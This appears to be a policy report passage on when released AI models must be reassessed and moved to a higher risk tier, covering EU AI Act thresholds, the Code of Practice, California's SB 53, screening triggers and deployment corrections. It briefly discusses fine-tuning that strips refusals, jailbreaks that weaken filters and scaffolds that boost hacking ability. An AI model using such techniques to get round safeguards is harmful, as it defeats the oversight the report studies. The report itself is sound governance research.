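No human other than Zhu coded the material independently, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote one of the policies being compared. Using the second coders' judgments would have lowered the main rate in the sample from 58% to 52% or 55%, so the general result seems more reliable than the exact percentage. The unit of counting matters more, since the share of changes that readers couldn't fully identify fell from 64% to 49% when Zhu grouped them by section of the document.

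Anthropic is the only one of these developers to publish redlines, copies that mark every edit to the previous text. It has published them for five revisions but not for the largest, version 3.0. When it announced that version, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Such a list would have been a natural place to record a worrying ability discovered after release.

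A version number doesn't guarantee a fixed text. Developers replaced nine files in Zhu's collection with altered ones at the same address or under the same label, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. California's law and the EU's code already require developers to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can be enough. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Zhu thinks a redline would meet this requirement, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic's redline for the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, but readers could not have fully identified two of them from its written summaries alone.

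## When does the law treat a changed model as a new one?

Developers can loosen their own frameworks, and most of the developers Zhu studied have done so in at least one place. A law is harder for them to change. But a law that gives duties to whoever puts a product on the market needs some way to tell a changed product from a new one. For AI systems in sensitive settings such as hiring and policing, the European Union's AI Act looks at how a change affects the system. For general-purpose models, it looks mostly at how much computing an outsider used to make the change.

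### High-risk systems

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk because of its use. The listed uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices is a separate category. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

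The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the definition of a substantial modification did not change. A change to a system already on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

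Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applicants. If its original assessment covered monthly retraining on new applications within stated accuracy limits, that retraining needs no new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device makers clear some future changes in advance. The software company has to repeat the assessment if it switches to a language model it had not planned for and the ranking gets less accurate, or if it adapts the tool to help managers decide whom to dismiss. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

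This definition covers the whole system, so a new scaffold or tool can count even if the weights stay the same. In that respect, it matches how AI systems improve more closely than a rule about weights would.

But these rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities have made compliance harder than expected. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is unclear. Operators of older systems therefore have a reason not to modify them.

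The larger problem is that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include designing weapons or breaking into computers, so a chatbot that becomes able to help someone make a pathogen does not become high-risk under the Act. Mayer Brown reports that draft guidance would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude the high-risk uses, but those are still uses such as recruitment. The hazards that company tiers track fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

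### One third of the original compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret those rules to mean that a model begins with its large pretraining run and legally remains the same model whatever its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI thinks, the two would count as one model under this interpretation, despite the 29-point difference in their scores on graduate-level science questions.

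The provider of a model with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, whether or not the law treats a changed version as a new model.

The label matters more when an outsider makes the change, because it decides whether that person has any duties as a provider. The guidelines make a downstream modifier the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses compute. If the original training took C₀ operations and the modification takes ΔC, the modifier becomes a provider when

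ΔC > C₀ / 3.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is at 10^25:

| What an outsider does | Operations used in training | Share of the original | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a new scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tunes the model briefly | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | No |
| Adds a long course of reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No |
| Trains it on a very large new body of data | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

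The third row uses the same share of compute as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, which greatly improved the model's mathematics. An outsider who improved someone else's model as much with that share of compute would still be below the threshold at which the law treats it as a new model. A scaffold could triple the model's score on a hacking test without using any training compute.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. The modifier and the original developer train the same number of weights, so the ratio of their compute is close to the ratio of their data. The test is, in effect, whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much data as the developer. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* was about 600 times too small to meet this threshold.

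The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, calls it "primarily forward-looking" and leaves room to revise it.

An advantage of a test based on compute is that a small company can work out before it starts whether it will use a third of the original compute. It can't know in advance what a fine-tune will do to the model's ability in biology, and it probably has no means of testing that afterwards, so a rule based on capability would leave thousands of modifiers unsure whether they were breaking the law. However, the compute test doesn't cover most of the dangerous modifications described earlier, including the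 removal of a model's refusals, which takes almost no compute.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, it also remains uncertain in practice when a modifier becomes a provider. One reason may be that the criterion is a significant change, and the compute figure is only indicative. Someone who used 1% of the original compute to make a model much better at designing toxins would seem to meet the criterion but fall far short of the figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

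If a modifier can't be expected to know C₀ and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. For example, someone who spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying the model in the table is below the threshold of 10^25 if they know its training compute, but if the fixed threshold applies, it is about 3.3 × 10^24 and they become a provider.

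When the law treats a changed model as new, the modifier has to document only the modification, including the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must then notify the Commission and assess the model's risks.

### Moving into the systemic-risk tier

A model can also move into the systemic-risk tier after release. The threshold of 10^25 operations applies to cumulative training compute, so a developer has to keep counting. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 of further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it can foresee crossing the threshold, it has to notify the Commission earlier.

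If an outsider did the same extra training on the released weights, they would use 22% of the original compute, which is too little to make them a provider. The original developer would have done nothing. Apparently neither would have to notify anyone, although the resulting model could be identical.

The Commission can close this gap by designating a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation doesn't depend on compute, so it could apply to an unchanged model that turned out to be more capable than anyone had thought, provided the Commission notices.

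A provider can contest the classification, but under the guidelines it cannot argue that existing or planned safeguards exclude the model from the tier. This rule resembles the earlier suggestion that a developer should ignore a model's filters when grading it. Safeguards do still count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

The tier's definition also changes as the field advances. "High-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't treat that as a fixed level. That makes the tier an awkward measure of hazard, because a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen last year can still do so after better models have come out.

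### When a developer must update its Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spells out the Act's broad duties for models with systemic risk. Thirteen independent scientists led the drafting, including working group chairs Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald. Companies can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. In the report, they must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, and attackers getting around safeguards, though the Code sets no figure for it.

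The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is close to the list of assumptions that the FAA's certification rule suggested for AI.

A signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives examples, and they cover most of the changes that matter here:

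| Development | How the Code treats it |
|---|---|
| Further post-training | Named, if it materially changes what the model can or tends to do |
| Access to more tools | Named, on the same condition |
| More inference compute | Named, on the same condition |
| New uses, or integration into other systems | Named, if the change is material |
| A serious incident or near miss | Named, even if it involved only a similar model |
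| Better elicitation | Not named, but "model evaluation methods" that materially improve are |
| A condition listed in the report comes true | Named |

A scaffold built by an outsider would probably count as a new integration or as evidence that the original assessment is materially inaccurate. Both are among the Code's listed examples, although the list doesn't name outsiders' scaffolds. In either case, the developer would have to respond even though it had not changed the model.

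An update requires the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, but the developer doesn't need to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. IEC 61508 saves work in much the same way.

The deadline depends on whether the developer changed the model deliberately. If it did, it must finish the assessment and the report before customers get the new version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the grounds for doing so. Once the developer has approved an update, it must give the AI Office access within five business days. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more if it supplies an interim report.

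The Code doesn't define "reasonable" in days, but it sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes such a breach far easier, no fixed deadline applies until somebody uses it in one.

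Since the time limit starts when the developer becomes aware, a careless company could gain time by not looking. The Code partly prevents this by requiring monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards and watching software repositories and forums for patterns of use. Developers must also choose and justify their own trigger points for lighter tests, such as automated ones. These points can be based on time, training compute, user access, inference compute or other factors.

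The Code also requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as no riskier than a reference model already judged safe are exempt from this requirement. The developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. If its evaluators have just published a better elicitation method, the developer would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the method.

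### The dispute over six-monthly reports

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved reference model.

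Microsoft had objected to a fixed schedule while experts were still drafting the Code. It argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that reporting every six months was "not risk-based" and would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. It wanted developers to update their reports when a model's risk profile shifted substantially. Microsoft's German subsidiary submitted the paper to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) in Germany's lobbying register.

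The paper criticized a draft rule that would have required companies to report twice a year on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. Microsoft largely got what it wanted on this, since the final Code requires the assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework. The six-monthly rule for Model Reports is separate, and its exceptions address part of the complaint.

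Other companies shared the general concern. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* describes an open letter in which twelve European industry associations called the third draft an improvement but said its reporting duties were still too cumbersome. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access while they pushed for a weaker text. That is a serious complaint about how the Code was written, but it doesn't address Microsoft's point about wasted effort.

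A rule based only on major shifts relies on the developer to notice them and to call them major. A series of small gains may never look like a major shift, but a fixed assessment date forces the developer to consider them together. Microsoft's worry still has some merit, because Anthropic also found that frequent testing led to rushed work. Letting developers reuse the parts of an assessment that are still valid seems a fair compromise.

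However, the exceptions may be too generous. A developer can skip a report if the model's capabilities "have not changed", and it isn't clear whether an outsider's scaffold changes them. The scaffold raises the effective capability M(t) but leaves the assessed score C(w₀, e₀) the same, so a developer that reads "capabilities" narrowly could decide it has nothing to report. The schedule also covers only a company's most capable models, so an older open-weight model soon drops out even though people keep improving it.

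Microsoft's second objection bears more directly on scaffolds and tools. It wanted the Code to cover only what a developer can do to the model itself and to drop any duty to evaluate every existing and future deployment relevant to a risk. Taken literally, that duty would be impossible to meet, but developers who assessed models without considering the systems around them would miss gaps like the one between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. The final Code applies to models, not systems, but under its recitals, developers should consider the system architecture, other software and inference compute as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

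The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It may not fine anyone soon, since CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient.

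### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so it would not cover the model in the compute example. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could count a new set of tools as a substantial modification while another counts only retraining, and both would comply as long as they followed their own criteria.

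The advantage of this flexibility over the EU's compute test is that a developer can choose a criterion based on capability. The drawback, which the 737 MAX exposed, is that the company proposing the change also classifies it. But California requires large developers to publish their criteria, so outsiders can see when a company departs from them.

SB 53 places its duties on those who train a model themselves with the required amount of compute. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 1% of that compute therefore has no duty to report. Publishing a scaffold would not count as a critical safety incident, since that category covers events such as actual harm and loss of control. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but the law doesn't require them to retest a released model when someone finds a better way to use it.

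New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law because lawmakers amended it after it passed. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Faster reporting helps after an incident, but it does not make developers reassess a model that has improved unnoticed.

### Which changes each rule covers

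| Rule | New weights | New scaffold | Wider access | New knowledge about an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | If unplanned, and compliance or purpose changes | On the same conditions | On the same conditions | No new assessment |
| EU, outside modifiers | Above a third of the original compute | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | If the change is material | If material and the developer is aware of it | If material | Yes, if it undermines the justification |
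| California's SB 53 | If substantial by the developer's criteria | Depends on the same criteria | Depends on the same criteria | No specific duty to retest |

Of these, only the Code clearly covers new knowledge, as the American aviation law of 2020 does. The Code's weakness is that outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has complied. The AI Office receives the Model Report with no redactions except those national security laws require, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher who publishes a better scaffold may never learn whether the developer reassessed the model because of it.

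## What events could trigger a re-tiering?

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose many of the points at which they retest a model. A trigger is a defined event or measurement that obliges someone to reassess a model's tier. The reassessment may well leave the tier where it was, so a sensitive trigger costs money and staff time but doesn't by itself change anyone's obligations. Developers and regulators have six main kinds to choose from:

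| Trigger | What it responds to | Who can notice it | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The date | Anyone | Everything between two dates | A reassessment every time, needed or not |
| Further training | New weights, or the compute spent on them | Whoever does the training | Scaffolds, prompts and tools | Little to notice, then a reassessment |
| A change in product, tools or compute budget | What users or the model can newly reach | The developer, or the customer who makes the change | Changes on other people's computers | A possible delay to the launch |
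| A repeated screening test | The model's score with the best public scaffold | Anyone who can run the model | Private scaffolds, and skills outside the test | A few thousand dollars a run |
| An outside result | A published demonstration of higher capability | Anyone who reads it | Whatever people keep to themselves | Time to reproduce it |
| Incidents and usage data | What people do with the model | The host, victims and investigators | Capabilities nobody has used yet | Monitoring, and harm already done |

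None of these triggers would be enough alone. A developer that reassessed only after further training would miss any capabilities added by new scaffolds, and one that waited for incidents would discover a new capability only after it had caused harm.

### Changes that somebody decides to make

Further training and product changes are the easiest to handle, because whoever decides on them can test the model first. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a rule for this might look like. It is a template for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the EU Code. The developer runs light tests, which can be automated, at points such as these:

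- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of post-training
- before a new team gets access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or starts running significant operations inside the company
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks

The developer also carries out a full assessment before release and repeats it whenever there is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access, or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risks. In a November 2025 revision, METR has the developer repeat the full assessment every six months for its most capable models, with the same exceptions as the Code.

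The template is more specific about what happens before release than after it. Its list of light tests applies "during development", whereas the Code calls for such tests throughout a model's life. After release, the imaginary developer relies mostly on monitoring and on the word "material", which has no numerical threshold. METR notes that it made the trigger points less specific when it updated the template to match the final Code. The template is clearer than the Code in naming elicitation among the changes that call for an updated Model Report. METR doesn't recommend the template as an example of good practice, and says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

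A regulator that monitored access to large numbers of AI chips could probably spot a big training run, but not an enhancement that needs little compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended extending any such regime to cover enhancements and deployment.

### Evidence from outside the company

Someone who builds a better scaffold is the first to know what it can do, and may never tell the model's developer. If they publish it, attackers can read about it the same day. A developer could improve its chances of hearing about such scaffolds early by paying for results, as Palisade did with its crowdsourced hacking contests.

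The UK government's AI Security Institute ran an *evals bounty* in 2024 that invited outsiders to submit tests for autonomous AI. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved performance, so that it would not underestimate the models it tested. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total. That is cheap compared with a full reassessment, though a scaffold that greatly improved an attacker's results might be worth far more to a criminal.

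Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, concluded that bounties for finding safety problems in AI were probably worth trying, at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme. It expected them to work less well than software companies' bug bounties, because AI developers can't fix problems as quickly. Slow fixes matter less when a bounty is used to trigger re-tiering, since the developer is paying for information and can act on it in other ways. A more serious concern is that Rethink Priorities was unsure whether bounties would still do more good than harm as models became more dangerous. If a developer pays people to find the best hacking scaffold, whoever finds it could also misuse it. Vetting entrants and requiring private reports would reduce this risk but not remove it.

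As a last resort, an incident can reveal that a model needs a new tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 discussion that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It recommends that developers classify a system repeatedly, from a forecast before pretraining to reassessments after release. It also warns that developers and regulators may fail to predict every later improvement, in which case detecting incidents might be the only way to learn of a new capability before it causes a catastrophe.

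Using small incidents to trigger a re-tiering is more promising for hacking than for biology. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor cyberattacks before major ones, because attackers will exploit easy weaknesses in poorly defended systems first. Companies and governments already have ways to report such attacks. Biological weapons may not produce a similar series of small warnings, since the first incident could be the catastrophe that the tier was meant to prevent.

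A developer also has to decide which incidents matter. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI after release, recommends escalating incidents by severity, not by the number of reports. Under that rule, one working attack on a power grid would start a reassessment, though a thousand complaints about clumsy phishing emails might not.

The Oxford group added changes outside the model as a reason to reassess it. A new and skilled group of attackers might appear, or someone might discover a jailbreak that makes existing models easier to misuse. The developer could then combine its old test results with the new threat information, without measuring the model's capabilities again. Governments would have to supply much of that information, since they are better placed than AI companies to study malicious groups.

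### How often to test

Elapsed time is a crude trigger, but it works even when nobody has noticed a change. Choosing the interval is hard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, suggested repeating a light risk assessment on released models every three months. Anthropic also once used three months, and the Code uses six. A simple calculation shows what the choice of interval depends on.

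Suppose a full reassessment costs c and the developer runs one every T years, at a yearly cost of c/T. Suppose also that the model crosses a threshold at a rate of λ times a year, and that each year a crossing goes undetected causes expected harm worth h. A crossing is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for T/2. The expected harm per year is then λhT/2, and the total yearly cost is

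c/T + λhT/2.

More frequent tests increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (λh)).

With c = $1 million, λ = 0.5 and h = $16 million, T is √(2/8) = 0.5 years, or six months. The total is $4 million a year, split equally between tests and expected harm. Halving the interval to three months or doubling it to twelve would raise the total by only a quarter, to $5 million.

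Both λ and h are guesses. Developers can estimate c from their own bills, but nobody has recorded how often later enhancements push released models across a threshold. The harm, h, is even harder to estimate because it depends on rare disasters. Suppose the disaster would cost $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a year in which a crossing goes undetected adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of that disaster, h is $20 million and the best interval is a little over five months. If it adds a 1 in 100 chance, h is $2 billion and the best interval is 16 days. No existing evidence would let a developer choose confidently between those two probabilities.

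The formula is still useful in reverse, to work out the value of λh that a developer's reassessment interval implies. A developer that reassesses every six months, at a cost of $1 million each time, is acting as if λh were $8 million a year. With a three-month interval, the implied figure would be $32 million a year. Someone who disagrees with the interval can then dispute a specific figure.

The calculation also assumes that each test detects any crossing that has already happened. If each test instead has an independent 50% chance of detecting it, a crossing goes undetected for an average of 1.5T, and the best interval in the example falls from six months to about three and a half. But a test that misses a capability because it uses an old scaffold will probably miss it again, so running it more often won't help.

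Detecting a hazard reduces harm only if the developer can act on it. If the developer of an open-weights model could prevent only a tenth of the harm, the relevant h would be $1.6 million and the best interval between tests would rise to about 19 months. Frequent tests would then bring little benefit, and the money would be better spent on more rigorous testing before release.

### A cheap screen before the full reassessment

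A developer can shorten the interval without paying for a full reassessment every time. It runs a cheap test often and pays for the expensive one only when the result is worrying:

1. Every month, the developer runs the model on a set of automated tasks with the best public scaffold and a realistic token budget.
2. It compares the score with an alarm line that it set in advance, some way below the threshold.
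3. If the score is below the line, it records the result and does nothing more.
4. If the score reaches the line, it carries out a full reassessment, with experts, fine-tuning and longer tasks. A product change, outside result or serious incident can also lead directly to this step.
5. It changes the tier only if the full reassessment shows that the model has crossed the threshold.

The EU Code already has roughly this structure. Its text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for companies to combine light tests with monitoring and information about serious incidents, and then, depending on what they find, to broaden or deepen the assessment or carry out a full one. The Code does not specify which results should trigger the next stage, so a company could run the light tests as asked and never act on them.

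*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes making that decision less arbitrary by treating the detection of a change as a statistical hypothesis test. The paper is about medical AI, where the usual worry is that a tool gets worse after release, and it cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The same approach works for detecting gains in capability, because the developer can calculate in advance how often the screen will raise a false alarm or miss a real gain.

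The invented model from earlier has a threshold of 60 and an assessed score of 50. Its alarm line is set at 55, and each month the developer screens it on 100 tasks drawn at random from a large bank. If its true score is 50, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so the score will reach 55 by luck about 16% of the time. Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error.

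| Tasks in each screen | False alarm in any one month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance that one screen misses a model at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 88% | 15% |
| 400 | 2% | 24% | 2% |

The larger screen is clearly worth having. It would cost $4,000 a month at $10 a task, about what AISI paid on average for its long hacking runs. A single false alarm would trigger a full reassessment, which costs $1 million in the interval example.

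These percentages cover only error from the chance selection of tasks. The screen can also be wrong because its tasks differ from the ones that matter, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix that.

### One model's year

Suppose a developer releases this model in January as a hosted service and tests its hacking ability with the 400-task screen. Each screening task takes a skilled person no more than a few hours, while the full assessment also includes tasks that take several days.

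| Month | What happens | Screening score | What a full assessment would find | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The model is released | 50 | 50 | Starts monthly screening |
| April | An outsider publishes a new scaffold | 57 | 52 | Reassesses fully and keeps the tier |
| July | The developer adds a workspace tool | 53 | 62 | Launches the tool after a light test |
| November | Outside researchers publish a result | 53 | 62 | Reassesses fully and raises the tier |

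The April result is a false alarm. The scaffold's author had tuned it on public exercises very similar to the ones in the screen, so the scaffold raised the screening score by seven points but helped only slightly on unfamiliar tasks. The developer spends $1 million to learn this and replaces the compromised tasks, which brings later screening scores back down.

In July, the developer adds a workspace where the model can save files and continue a job for days. It runs the screening test with the new tool, as METR's template would suggest, and the score barely changes because the screening tasks are too short for the workspace to matter. The model is now well past the threshold on the long tasks, but the developer misses this and launches the tool.

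Four months later, an outside research group shows the model completing a simulated network attack that takes several days. The developer reproduces the result, runs a full reassessment and raises the tier. At the earlier figure of $16 million a year, the delay has cost about $5.3 million in expected harm, compared with $1 million for a full assessment in July.

More frequent screening would not have caught the change, since all the screens had the same blind spot. A full reassessment every six months would have caught it in October, only a month before the outsiders did. It would be better for some product changes to trigger a full reassessment whatever the screen shows. A tool that lets a model work for much longer than it did in testing is a good candidate. The developer also controlled the launch date, so it could have waited for the reassessment's result.

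The underlying mistake was an unwritten assumption that the model could not work on one task for days. A safety case could make such assumptions easier to find. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Caputo and colleagues suggest that developers could use one to show that their safeguards have brought a model's risk below the relevant threshold.

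A safety case can go out of date. In a dynamic safety case, the developer keeps the argument current by linking its claims to measurements. One claim might be that no public scaffold raises the hacking score above 55, and another that filters stop 99% of known attacks. If a measurement contradicts a claim, the developer can see which conclusions depended on it and reassess them. This would recover some of the benefit of change impact analysis. But the developer still has to think of each claim beforehand. If nobody had included one about task length, no measurement would have contradicted the argument in July.

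In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest how to choose the measurements. They pair each indicator of risk, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach its own threshold. Both thresholds depend on how much risk society will tolerate, which the researchers would express as a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

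This helps with re-tiering because a change in either number can trigger a reassessment. A new jailbreak that lowers the filters' success rate would count, and so would a better scaffold. However, it is hard to connect a test score to a real probability. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of success rose by, say, 10 percentage points. The answers would be better than an arbitrary threshold, but still opinions about events that have rarely or never happened.

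### Would these triggers work in practice?

Screening could spare developers much of the work of constant reassessment. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, a commentary on the EU Code, warns that drawing out a model's capabilities now takes considerable computing and time. A developer that fully reassessed ten released models twice a year would spend $20 million at the earlier price. Screening all ten every month with 400 tasks would cost $480,000 a year, and false alarms would lead to about three unnecessary reassessments. The total would be roughly $3 million, plus the cost of any necessary reassessments.

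The number of old models keeps growing, so Caputo and colleagues suggest sorting them into families and testing one representative of each with the newest methods. Models trained with similar compute and data probably respond similarly, though they admit that researchers still need to establish whether this is true. *Frontier AI Regulation* would let some models leave close monitoring. If an assessment finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer monitors the model for a period such as 12 months and may then classify it as posing no severe risk. That seems too generous, since a powerful scaffold could appear after the monitoring ends. Continuing to screen these models, but less often, would take little effort and let developers revise the classification if needed.

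Customers may have more reason than developers to object to re-tiering. A company that builds a product on a model won't want its obligations to change whenever a new scaffold comes out. Most reassessments would leave the tier unchanged, which partly addresses this concern. A developer can also avoid needless switching by setting a higher threshold for moving up than for moving down. If a model moves up at 60 but moves down only below 50, scores that vary between 58 and 62 won't keep changing its tier.

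Customers also face uncertainty when there are no triggers. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined American rules for buying military software, using an AI targeting system as one of its scenarios. It found reasonably clear provisions for monitoring and updates after purchase, but no clear triggers for detecting that performance had drifted, retraining the system or authorising it again. Under such rules, a buyer has to argue about each change separately. With published criteria, customers would at least know in advance what could affect them. Some uses may be unsuitable whatever the criteria are, and *Frontier AI Regulation* advises against relying on a model where withdrawing it quickly would itself be dangerous.

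It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can see what outsiders do. Developers reveal little about even their own changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that a 2025 index of transparency among AI developers found disclosure after release to be one of their weakest areas. Their promises to watch other people's work tend to be vague. In one framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the company says it follows technical developments through "engagement with peer companies and the wider AI community", but doesn't say what it would do about them. The reviewers gave that framework 25% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements.

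*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the periodic reports required under the EU's AI Act might not let regulators monitor AI agents effectively, and recommends ongoing visibility into how the agents behave. When the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called for a foresight unit and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

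For hosted models, the developer, outside researchers and regulators could together see a large share of the changes. The developer has the usage logs, researchers know the latest scaffolds, and a regulator can receive confidential reports from several companies. Someone has to be responsible for combining this information, which is a strong argument for the foresight unit. The objection still largely holds for open weights, because there may be nothing to observe until someone uses a privately modified copy.

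The remaining problem is that the developer usually decides whether its own trigger has been met. Caputo and colleagues expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, especially with the most advanced and dangerous systems. They think auditors and government mandates would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The participants agreed that the current division of work between companies, governments and third parties is probably not the best.

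Setting numerical thresholds in advance would help, because a developer can dispute whether a change is material more easily than whether 57 exceeds a threshold of 55. The developer could also have to send a regulator its reasons for deciding against a reassessment, much as reactor licensees do under 10 CFR 50.59. Campos and colleagues would add an internal audit function independent enough to challenge management's decisions.

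A stronger safeguard would let someone other than the developer start the reassessment. An accredited evaluator with access to the model could run the monthly screen, and a result above the alarm line would oblige the developer to act even if it disagreed. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that evaluators who depend financially on the companies they assess will reproduce those companies' conflicts of interest. It therefore calls for financial independence, formal accreditation and enforceable reporting duties, all established before release. An independent evaluator could still choose poor tasks or miss a private scaffold, but it would not lose sales by reporting a high score.

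## What can be done when a released model moves up a tier?

A higher tier calls for stronger safeguards, but a developer can add them only to copies of the model that it controls. The developer therefore has many options for a hosted model and very few for one with open weights.

### Restricting a hosted model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the fullest early account of a provider's options. It draws on cybersecurity incident response and covers cases where tests before release missed a danger or later improvements made a released model dangerous. It lists 20 measures that limit who can use the model, how much they can use it, which features they can use and for what purpose, or that shut the model down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats these categories and refers readers to the earlier report for details.

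The main options, from mild to severe, are:

| Measure | What the provider does | What it costs customers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Keeps and examines more records of use | Privacy |
| Stronger classifiers | Blocks more requests | Refusals of harmless work |
| Usage limits | Caps prompts or tokens per hour | Long jobs slow down or stop |
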